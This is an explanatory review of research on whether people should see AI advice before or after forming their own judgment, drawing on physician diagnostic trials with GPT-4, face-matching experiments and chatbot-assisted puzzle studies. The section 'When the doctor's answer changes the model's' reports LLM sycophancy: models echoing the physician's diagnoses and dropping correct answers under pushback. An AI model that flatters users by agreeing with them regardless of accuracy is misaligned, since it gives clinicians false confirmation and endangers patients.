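Most of the AI systems in these experiments gave a score, a flag or a short answer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can list several possible diagnoses, give the evidence for each and answer questions about them. In AI-follow, it can also read the doctor's answer before giving its own, so the doctor's judgment can influence the advice, which was impossible with a risk score or a red triangle beside an X-ray.

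### Doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4.

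For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. The three diagnoses and their findings accounted for 15 marks, and the final diagnosis and next steps for four. A physician could therefore choose the wrong final diagnosis and still score well, so a score of 75% does not mean that three diagnoses in four were right.

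Access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the physicians' scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was two percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, using a prompt the researchers had refined in advance. The physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Goh and colleagues suggest that training might have helped them get more from it.

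Physicians sometimes gain from plain access to GPT-4. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with a similar design, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, such as which tests and treatments to choose, as the cases unfolded. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone. A more recent trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM certified for medical use in the European Union, again found no gain in diagnostic accuracy. The LLM only shortened the time per case, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026).

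### A set procedure in two orders

Several of the researchers behind the 2024 trial then tested whether a fixed procedure would close the gap between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused the six cases and the marking scheme. The researchers gave GPT-4 a long set of standing instructions without retraining it. These told it to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's, and synthesise the two in a table showing which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

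The 70 participants were 39 residents, who are still in specialist training, and 31 attending physicians, who have finished it. Nearly all practised internal medicine. The 27 people in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system, read its diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their answers. The 43 people in the AI-follow group answered with their usual resources, pasted in the case along with their answers, and read the AI's analysis and the synthesis. They then had to decide whether to keep or revise their answers.

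| | Usual resources | AI-follow | AI-first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Cases scored | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Mean time per case | – | 688 seconds | 631 seconds | – |

The AI-first group scored 9.9 points higher than physicians using their usual resources, and the AI-follow group scored 6.8 points higher. The three-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). The AI-first group was also 57 seconds faster per case, but this too could be due to chance. Six people in the AI-follow group had not followed the instructions in every case, and when they were excluded, the time difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

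The paper gives three figures for the AI alone: a mean of 87% in the results, a median of 89.5% in the discussion, and an unlabeled 90% in the abstract. The median appears beside the 92% median from the 2024 trial. The 90% appears next to the other groups' means, but it matches the median after rounding. The fair comparison is between means, so the AI-first group (85%) scored two points below the AI and the AI-follow group (82%) scored five points below.

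Neither order produced complementarity. The AI alone scored 12 points higher than the physicians' unaided answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs usually do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger partner. Everett and colleagues report no significant difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it, but they scored only 30 AI responses, too few to show that the two were equally good. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials of LLMs in medicine and also found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

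### Final diagnoses and next steps

The two orders differed most clearly on the four marks for the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these (interval 1.1 to 16, p = 0.026), or about a third of a mark per case. On the other 15 marks, the two groups were less than half a point apart.

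This result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The researchers compared the groups with a t-test, which treats every case as independent, but each physician completed about four cases and some physicians are better than others. Their test of the overall score accounted for differences between physicians. Chance is also more likely to produce a difference on some part of the marking scheme than on the overall score.

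In the AI-follow group, physicians' scores on the actionable decisions rose between their first and final answers in 52 of the 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Physicians gained 102 marks in total and lost 13. In eight cases the score rose from zero to the maximum of four, while all but one of the losses were of a single mark.

Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the case rather than from the AI. The AI-follow group had extra time with the case and had to reconsider every answer, and no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Physicians are unlikely to have gone from zero to four marks by rereading alone, but it is harder to tell what caused the one-mark gains, which occurred in 23 of the 52 cases.

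### Problems with the comparison

Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five people rather than individuals, and people in the same session may have had more in common than people chosen at random. The AI-first group had 27 people and the AI-follow group had 43, with different mixes of hospitals. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston supplied 56% of the AI-first group and 35% of the AI-follow group, while Stanford supplied 7% and 21%. The main analysis allowed for differences between physicians and between cases but not between sessions, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

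The researchers planned for enough cases to detect a difference of ten points between the orders. A true difference of three or four points, which would matter across thousands of patients, could easily go undetected in a trial of this size. Still, the interval makes it unlikely that AI-follow was more than about two points better. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had reported the same numbers in a preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, and said only that the orders did not differ significantly. The published version adds that the trial may have lacked precision and describes its results as exploratory.

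The two groups differed in more than order. AI-follow physicians saw the synthesis straight after the AI's analysis, while for AI-first physicians it was optional. The model failed to produce the synthesis in 10% of AI-follow cases. Only 11% of the AI-first group wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, compared with 33% of the AI-follow group. A three-point difference between the groups could therefore reflect the order, the synthesis, the amount of discussion or a combination of these.

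The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% baseline comes from the AI-follow group's first answers. The AI-follow gain is therefore a change within the same physicians, while the AI-first gain is a difference between 27 physicians and 43 others. If the AI-follow group happened to contain weaker diagnosticians, the AI-first procedure would look better than it is.

People may also try less hard on a first answer when they know that help is coming. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) included a separate group without AI, which allows a check. Before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, physicians in the AI group had the right diagnosis among their first three choices in 25% of the kidney cases, compared with 37% for physicians who never had AI. Lower effort could explain the gap, but so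 could a chance difference between the groups. Lower effort is less of a concern in Everett's trial, because the 75% is almost the same as the 74% that the 2024 control group scored on the same cases.

The comparison between the two trials is weaker evidence. Everett and colleagues attribute the gains, which the 2024 trial did not find, to the set procedure, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians also differed in their experience with AI. In the 2024 trial, 14 of 50 had used an LLM at most once, while in the later trial only six of 70 had never used generative AI. Only a trial that randomised physicians between ordinary ChatGPT and the customised version could separate the effect of the procedure from that of experience.

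### When the doctor's answer changes the model's

The session facilitator noticed that the model's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just entered. The researchers then examined a random sample of 29 cases from each order, drawn from two of the six vignettes. In the AI-follow cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. To estimate the overlap expected without any influence, the researchers compared the model's lists from AI-first cases, in which it had seen no physician's answers, with the diagnoses that AI-follow physicians had given for the same vignettes. These lists included all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases (one of 29). For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of AI-follow cases and 24% of the comparison cases.

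The model had standing instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. Such an instruction is unreliable because an LLM generates its text from everything in the conversation, and the physician had pasted in their opinion together with the case. Everett and colleagues also point to how developers train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. People tend to prefer agreement, so the training can produce **sycophancy**, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right.

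This is anchoring in reverse, and it makes the model's second opinion less useful. In an invented example, each case has two possible diagnoses. The doctor picks the right one 75% of the time, the model working alone picks it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table compares this model with one that repeats the doctor's answer in half of the cases and works alone in the rest.

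| Per 100 cases | Model works alone | Model repeats the doctor half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model agree | 68 | 84 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 83% |
| Doctor's 25 errors on which the model gives the right answer | 21 | 11 |

The repeating model agrees with the doctor more often, but its agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. One in six agreed answers is wrong, and a doctor who treats agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident in those answers. The model also points out only half as many of the doctor's errors. In both groups of the trial, 96% to 97% of the physicians said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. In the AI-follow group, some of that confidence probably came from the AI repeating the physicians' own ideas.

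The break-even formula assumes that the AI's accuracy, *a*, is the same in both orders. That is reasonable for an image classifier, but a chatbot that is shown the doctor's answer can have a different *a* in AI-follow. In the example, *a* falls from 85% to 80%, but it would rise if the doctor were the better diagnostician. Everett and colleagues scored the model's responses only in the AI-first group, so nobody knows whether its accuracy fell in their AI-follow group.

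Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the effect on a much larger scale, using simulated conversations instead of live physicians. They first reran the trial's cases with GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, using the answers physicians had submitted. The model's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's in 8% of runs when the model was given only the case, and in 79% when it was also given the physician's answers. This confirms the pattern in the small sample from two vignettes.

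They then gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, some at several reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in all. Each model analysed a case alone, with an expert's list that included the right diagnosis, or with the same list with that diagnosis removed. The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20 percentage points on average, although some of that gain was just copying. The incomplete list lowered it by 5 points on average and by 30 for GPT-4o. Some models barely changed, and the difference was close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

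Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute the model's final diagnosis. GPT-4o always corrected a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also abandoned a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with extended reasoning abandoned a right diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but it corrected a wrong one only about 27% of the time. A model that is less likely to accept a doctor's errors may therefore also be less likely to accept the doctor's corrections, a trade-off like the one between *r* and *w* for people.

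Two remedies look practical. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the doctor's input saying that the doctor was unsure, and this restored the lost accuracy in the three newer models on which they tried it. For models that readily agree with the user, they recommend getting the model's analysis before entering the doctor's. The doctor need not see that analysis first. Software could send the model only the case, withhold its answer until the doctor has recorded a judgment, and then show both. That would keep the record of unaided judgments that AI-follow provides and prevent the doctor's opinion from influencing the model. Neither team tested this arrangement, although some of the physicians who broke Everett's instructions came close to it when they pasted in only the case.

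### What the trial shows about overreliance

Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice and did not analyse the cases by whether the model was right, so neither *r* nor *w* can be calculated from their results. Overreliance may explain some of the 12 cases in which AI-follow physicians lost marks, but a physician might also have abandoned a good answer when the AI's advice was sound. Losses in the AI-first group cannot be counted, because nobody recorded what those physicians would have answered alone.

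The result also fits the break-even formula, which usually favours AI-first when the AI is strong, as GPT-4 was on these six cases. The trial therefore gives some support for showing advice first when it is usually good, but almost no evidence on how the two orders compare when it is wrong. A trial in Pakistan did include planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) reports that physicians with access to the flawed advice scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those with accurate advice.

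In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured overreliance on LLM advice within AI-follow. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing advice from CORA, an LLM system that cites medical sources. Their published counts are enough to separate the 644 decisions on which CORA was right from the 92 on which it was wrong.

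| Share of physicians' answers that were right | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong | 52% | 34% |
| All decisions | 71% | 83% |

CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the decisions. With its advice, physicians gained 12 points overall but still did worse than CORA alone, and they lost 18 points on the questions where the advice was wrong. When physicians had the right answer and CORA did not, they gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). In Campagner's seven sets of clinical data, all but one of the equivalent figures were between 9% and 22%.

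Citations may be one reason. The physicians rated whether each source supported CORA's answer. They gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. They also accepted correct advice more often when it seemed well supported (77% against 34%). But the researchers did not vary the citations at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

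The nephrologists and other physicians in Bentegeac's trial seem to have been far more resistant to GPT-5's suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, they corrected 85 of 178 responses (48%). They lost only one of 69 right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appears to cover every right first answer in the AI group, since it equals 25% of that group's roughly 270 responses. It would then include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so one in 69 understates how often wrong advice changed a right answer. The main failure in this trial was underreliance. The physicians' final top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

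### Other evidence on order with language models

Chanda's and Bentegeac's trials tested only AI-follow, so they cannot show whether physicians would have accepted more good advice, or more bad advice, if they had seen it first. But late LLM advice can clearly help. Physicians who had already answered gained 12 points in dermatology and 32 in nephrology, and those in Everett's trial gained seven. These gains count against an argument for AI-first based on older diagnostic software. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites earlier research in which that software's suggestions helped physicians before they had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. Late LLM advice might still help less than early advice.

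In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants wrote essays from a set of documents, with access to an LLM early, late, throughout or not at all. When time was short, those with early or continuous access wrote the best essays. When they had enough time, those with late access did best, and there was a trend towards worse essays with early or continuous access than with no access. People who worked alone first then used the LLM to check their own thinking. The benefit of early access when time was short agrees with the alien puzzles, where seeing the AI's advice first let people work faster under time pressure. These results suggest that the best order for a doctor may depend on how long the appointment is.

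In the trials by Everett, Chanda and Bentegeac, physicians had the whole written case or question from the start, so it was clear whether the AI's advice came before or after their first judgment. A real consultation has no clear point of first judgment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming their first ideas, so its advice came neither clearly first nor clearly second. Better decisions also may not improve patients' health, at least in the short term. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that, in a large trial, a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

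## Face matching: advice always shown, shown on request, or shown only on disagreement

The meal experiment pooled on-demand advice with two other designs, so its results do not show the effect of on-demand advice alone. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested on-demand and conditional advice separately and compared each with AI-first. In three preregistered experiments, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person.

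Border officers and shop assistants match a face to a photo when they check ID. This is surprisingly hard with strangers. People get 20% to 30% of face pairs wrong on standard tests, according to Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The best facial recognition software does much better but still makes mistakes, so many organisations keep a person in charge of the final decision.

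Kokje and colleagues recruited people living in Germany through Prolific, an online research platform. Each face pair was two greyscale, front-facing photographs of men with neutral expressions, and half the pairs showed the same man. Facenet, an openly available neural network, labelled every pair "match" or "mismatch" and was right on 92.5% of them, or 37 in every block of 40. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

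### Advice on request

In Experiment 1a, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of faces. The AI's label appeared with the faces on half of the pairs. On the other half, people saw only the faces and could press a key to see the label, without having to record an answer first.

Participants who could request advice did so on 26.5% of the pairs. They followed advice they had requested more often than advice that appeared automatically. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The study's statistical model estimates accuracy for a typical person and pair at 94.8% with AI-first and 94.4% with advice on request, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255).

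The small gap hides larger effects that cancel out. Splitting the on-demand pairs by whether the person asked, and by whether the AI was right, gives these odds of a right answer relative to AI-first:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person asked for the advice | 1.50 | 0.74 |
| Person did not ask | 0.72 | 1.95 |

People who asked for advice did better when it was right and may have done worse when it was wrong, though the latter effect was not statistically significant. People who didn't ask avoided the AI's errors but missed its help. Because the AI was usually right and people usually didn't ask, missed help was the most common loss. It offset the gains from asking for advice that was right and the benefit of avoiding the AI's errors.

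These odds don't show the effect of pressing the key, because people chose when to press it. Someone who asks is probably unsure, and so has more reason to follow any answer. The comparison between the two designs is fairer, because the researchers decided which pairs came with which design. It showed no overall benefit.

On-demand advice works well only if people know when they need it. In a harder face-matching test by Hua and colleagues, 129 people rated their confidence before seeing any advice. Their confidence only partly predicted their accuracy. Answers they called a guess were right 57% of the time, and answers they called definite were right 74% of the time. They guessed on 26% of the pairs, almost exactly the share on which Kokje's participants asked for help. If they had asked for advice only when guessing, they would have received it on about a third of the pairs they got wrong.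 The comparison is rough because the two studies used different faces, but it suggests why so many errors remain when people have to ask for advice.

### A similarity score on request

In Experiment 1b, 77 people always saw the AI's match or mismatch label. A similarity score, shown as a percentage and calculated from the same network's output, appeared either with every pair or only on request. Scores above 60% counted as a match. Earlier face-matching studies had found that such scores did not stop people from accepting wrong advice. Kokje and colleagues wondered whether the scores would help more if people saw them only when they wanted them.

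Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs. People asked for the score on 12.6% of the pairs, and when they asked, they followed the AI's label less often.

This reverses the pattern in Experiment 1a, probably because people asked out of different kinds of doubt. In Experiment 1a, people who couldn't decide asked for an answer and tended to take it. In Experiment 1b they already had the AI's answer, so those who asked for more information were mostly people who suspected it was wrong. They asked on 19.9% of the pairs when the label was wrong and on 12.0% when it was right, so their suspicion had some basis. But they got only a single percentage, which didn't show which feature of the faces had led the network to its answer and did little to reassure someone who doubted a correct label.

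When the label was right, people who asked for the score were less accurate than people who saw it automatically (odds ratio 0.70). Kokje and colleagues conclude that the scores were detrimental, but the evidence is weak because people probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where they would have done worse anyway. They also say in the abstract that showing scores on request reduced overreliance. Average accuracy on wrong labels was highest when people had asked for the score, but there were only about 92 such answers, and the difference was not significant.

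### Advice only after a conflicting answer

In a companion study, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje's group had found that accuracy dropped steeply when people saw wrong predictions from the start, and suggested giving the AI's answer only as a second opinion. Experiment 2 tested a version of that idea. Its 86 participants each judged 40 pairs with no AI, 40 with AI-first advice and 40 with conditional advice. In the conditional condition, they first answered alone and saw the AI's label only if it contradicted their answer. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers had explained this rule and warned them that a disagreement did not mean they were wrong.

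People were significantly more accurate with either AI-first or conditional advice than with none. They averaged 93.17% with conditional advice, just above the AI's own 92.5%, and 92.3% with AI-first advice (calculated from the published error rates). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs.

The published percentages convert into whole numbers of answers, which makes it possible to follow what happened under conditional advice.

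| Conditional advice, 3,440 answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3,182 | 258 |
| First answer agreed with the AI, so no advice appeared | 2,844 (all right) | 66 (all wrong) |
| First answer conflicted with the AI, so advice appeared | 338 | 192 |
| Person then switched to the AI's answer | 200 (became right) | 31 (became wrong) |
| Person kept the first answer | 138 (stayed wrong) | 161 (stayed right) |

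People switched in 231 of the 530 conflicts, or 43.6%. They switched in 59% of the conflicts where the AI was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they could tell right advice from wrong advice fairly well. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made visual choices, then heard from another person or an algorithm, and reversed 29.5% of the choices that the adviser disagreed with. Neither overall rate is good or bad in itself, because the best rate depends on how often the adviser is right.

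In Experiment 2, the AI was right in only 338 of the 530 cases (64%) where it disagreed with the person. Most of its correct labels never appeared, because the person had already given the same answer. When advice is shown only on disagreement, it is therefore much less accurate than the AI was in its designers' tests, and people have good reason to be sceptical of it.

The pair's lead over the AI, 23 answers out of 3,440, is too small to establish complementarity. People corrected 161 of the AI's errors but overrode 138 of its correct labels. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the margin of error on the pair's average is about ±0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.67-point lead. Some gain was plausible, because Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, found that combining human and machine decisions about faces helps more when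 the two are closer in accuracy, and people's first answers here were right 88.3% of the time. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person with advice scored below the software alone, but a relatively skilled subgroup with advice did better than either the subgroup or the software alone.

### The blind spot

Conditional advice looks safer than AI-first if one counts only the wrong labels that people saw and accepted. There were 31 of these under conditional advice (0.9% of all answers) and 73 under AI-first (2.1%). That count leaves out the cases in which the system had nothing to display:

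1. The person looks at a pair and gives the wrong answer.
2. The AI has made the same mistake.
3. The software compares the two answers, finds no conflict and displays nothing.
4. The person moves on to the next pair, and the error stands.

This happened in 66 of the 258 cases where the AI was wrong, or 25.6%. Adding them to the 31 gives 97 final answers that matched a wrong label, or 2.8% of the total, compared with 73 under AI-first. Conditional advice therefore did worse than AI-first on this measure, although the 31 alone had made it look better. It was significantly worse than AI-first when the AI was wrong and significantly better when the AI was right.

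Kokje and colleagues attribute the worse result to these shared errors, and note that conditional advice does better once those errors are excluded. That comparison is unfair to AI-first. With only two possible answers, a wrong label can conflict only with a correct first answer, so excluding the shared errors leaves only people who had already judged the pair correctly. They are then compared with everyone in the AI-first condition, including people who would have been wrong without advice. Those people can't be excluded, because participants in that condition never recorded a first answer.

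The counts also suggest that the blind spot is only part of the explanation. People made the 66 shared errors before the AI played any part, so they would presumably have made about as many on their own. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 74.4% for first answers to 62.4% after people saw the AI's conflicting answers, compared with 71.7% under AI-first. The extra harm therefore came from the 31 right answers that people abandoned when the AI contradicted them.

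The blind spot leaves no way to make up for those losses. When the AI is wrong, conditional advice can only turn right answers into wrong ones, so *w* in the formula for the pair's accuracy can't exceed the share of the AI's errors on which the person was right to begin with. Under AI-first, a wrong label may seem odd to someone and make them look again.

| Share of final answers that were right | AI-first | Conditional advice |
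|---|---|---|
| AI right (*r*) | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| AI wrong (*w*) | 71.7% | 62.4% |

Judging first usually lowers *r* and raises *w*, but here it raised *r* and lowered *w*. By these figures, conditional advice gives more right answers only if the AI is right more than about 85% of the time.

Showing the AI's answer on every pair would probably not correct errors that the person and the AI share. Hua and colleagues used AI-follow and showed the AI's answer whether or not it agreed with the person's. People called 34% of their answers definite before the advice and 44% afterwards, and agreement from the AI was much more likely than disagreement to raise their confidence. Someone who shares an error with the AI would therefore usually be reassured instead of seeing no advice. Kokje's participants knew that advice appeared only on disagreement, so they could also treat silence as agreement.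 Bringing in another person to settle disagreements, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), would also miss these shared errors.

### How sure people were after a conflict

After each conflict in Experiment 2, participants rated their confidence in their final answer from 1 to 7. They were most confident when they had rejected wrong advice. When they accepted correct advice, they were no more confident than people who had made an error.

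To accept correct advice, people have to conclude that they misjudged the faces, and the AI's label does not show them what they missed. People who reject wrong advice still have the evidence behind their first answer. A tendency to keep one's first answer does not explain the whole difference, because people who kept a wrong answer were less confident than those who kept a right one, so their confidence was a partial guide to whether they should have switched.

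Kokje and colleagues take the confidence ratings as a sign that people who have judged for themselves view contradictory advice with scepticism, which weakens automation bias. The researchers can't confirm this, because they did not collect confidence ratings under AI-first. People might be just as confident when they reject a wrong label that was there from the start.

### Too few wrong labels

The researchers kept the AI's real accuracy to make the experiments resemble actual use, so each person saw only three wrong labels per design in Experiment 2 and six in the other two. Statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, was therefore much lower for wrong advice than for right advice. With 258 answers per design, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so it would often miss a real difference of five or six points. A non-significant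 result on wrong advice, as in Experiments 1a and 1b, is weak evidence of whether a design reduces overreliance.

Experiment 2 has another limit that more participants would not fix. The AI got only nine of the 120 pairs of faces wrong, so the 258 answers all concerned the same nine pairs. People might find the software's other mistakes much easier or harder to notice. Each block also included an attention check in which the AI labelled a man and a woman as a match, and an error that obvious may have made people warier of the AI than they would be at work.

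Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, ran an AI-follow experiment in which they deliberately made the AI less accurate to get more cases of wrong advice. The 320 participants judged 30 pairs each, with 20 people per condition. One set of pairs was harder than the other, and the AI was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Normal pairs, before and after advice | Hard pairs, before and after advice |
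|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

On normal pairs, people mostly ignored the AI that was nearly always wrong. On hard pairs, it lowered their accuracy by 16 points, more than twice the gain from the accurate AI. After the hard pairs, people rated the two AIs about equally useful. Most hard pairs showed the same person in two photographs that did not look alike, so a wrong label often matched what people already suspected. With 20 people per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the large drop on hard pairs shows that recording an answer first offers little protection against wrong advice when the person has no firm basis for that answer.

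### Judging first or seeing the label at once

A University of Adelaide student thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), compared AI-follow, where people answer before seeing the AI's answer, with AI-first, where they see the AI's answer first. The task was face matching, and the AI was right 95% of the time. The 74 AI-follow participants were newly recruited, while the data for the 74 AI-first participants came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to the two designs. When the AI was wrong, 64.5% of AI-follow answers were right, compared with 68.2% of AI-first answers, the opposite of the predicted result. AI-follow participants' first answers on these pairs had been right about 78% of the time, so their accuracy fell about 14 points after they saw the AI's answer, close to the 12-point drop in Kokje's Experiment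 2.

In Hua's experiment, the faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds, and people gave both their first and final answers from memory. Advice from an AI that was right 92.3% of the time raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, with the largest gain when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But when the AI was wrong, they changed between 31% and 45% of their correct first answers to wrong ones, depending on the viewing time, compared with 16% in Kokje's experiment. Hua's task was harder, and people who doubted the AI could not look at the faces again.

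Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed advice may suit high-risk settings such as passport control, where scepticism matters more than speed, and that AI-first may suit low-risk ones. Their results for conditional advice don't support this, since people's final answers matched more of the AI's errors than under AI-first. On-demand advice fits the suggestion a little better, but its advantage when the AI was wrong was not significant. The participants were also not professionals. According to research the paper cites, matching faces for a living does not make people better at it, though officers may learn from experience how far to trust their software.

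Impostors are also much rarer at a border than in these experiments, where half of the pairs were mismatches. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* cites research in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly half when they made up a tenth. An officer who almost never meets an impostor is therefore more likely to answer "match" when one appears. If the software makes the same mistake, advice shown only on disagreement does not appear, and the impostor gets through without a second check.

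## Chatbots people may consult while they reason

Someone who uses a chatbot at work usually decides when to open it. They may ask before they have thought about the question, halfway through, or only to check an answer. This use most resembles on-demand advice, rather than AI-first or AI-follow, except that the person also chooses what to ask. Two research groups copied this arrangement while secretly controlling whether the chatbot was right, one with logic puzzles and the other with medical cases.

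### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which a total of 1,372 people solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

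The survey page had a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. It behaved normally on any other subject. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that participants were told they could use the AI but didn't have to.

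In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access opened it on 54.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they opened it, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

Across all the puzzles, whether or not they opened the chatbot, people with access answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without access. Access also made people more confident (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

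In the accuracy formula, *r* is 71.0% and *w* is 31.5%. If these rates stayed the same at other chatbot accuracies, access to the chatbot would help people on average when it was right more than about 36% of the time, but the pair would beat the chatbot only when it was right less than about 52% of the time. So these participants would gain a lot from access to any good chatbot but still do worse than the chatbot alone.

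Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning. In the analysis, however, they infer the difference from the answers, counting people who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered and those who rejected it and got the puzzle right as having offloaded. Someone who checked the explanation and was persuaded would therefore be counted the same way as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

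### Why follow rates are not effects

Shaw and Nave randomly assigned both access to the chatbot and whether it was right on each puzzle. The comparison of 45.8%, 71.0% and 31.5% is therefore randomised, but only because it counts every puzzle, including those on which people ignored the chat window.

Participants chose when to open the chat, so the 93% and 80% come from a self-selected group. People who trusted AI more opened it more often, and their odds of following wrong advice were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who enjoy thinking hard opened it less. If the half who were reluctant to open the chat had also had to read the chatbot's answers, they might well have rejected more of them. The finding about trust should also be read with caution, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, and using the chatbot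 may have changed their answers.

Follow rates also include people who would have given the same answer without the chatbot. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of.

Economists and medical researchers have a standard way round the selection problem, which is to start from the random offer and divide by take-up:

effect of consulting = (accuracy with access − accuracy without access) / share who consulted

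For right advice, this gives 25.2 / 0.544, a gain of about 46 percentage points. For wrong advice, it gives −14.3 / 0.528, a loss of about 27 points. On every 100 puzzles where people opened the chat and it was wrong, they gave its answer on 80, but they would have solved only about 27 of those without it. The calculation assumes that an unopened chat window has no effect, and it describes only the people who chose to open it.

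*Directional AI Advice* (2026) uses the same method in a hospital, giving patients access to a chatbot before randomly chosen appointments. Patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, employed people and first-time visitors used it more, so any difference between users and non-users would partly reflect who chose to use it. Because so few used it, any effect of the offer would be almost six times as large among the people who did.

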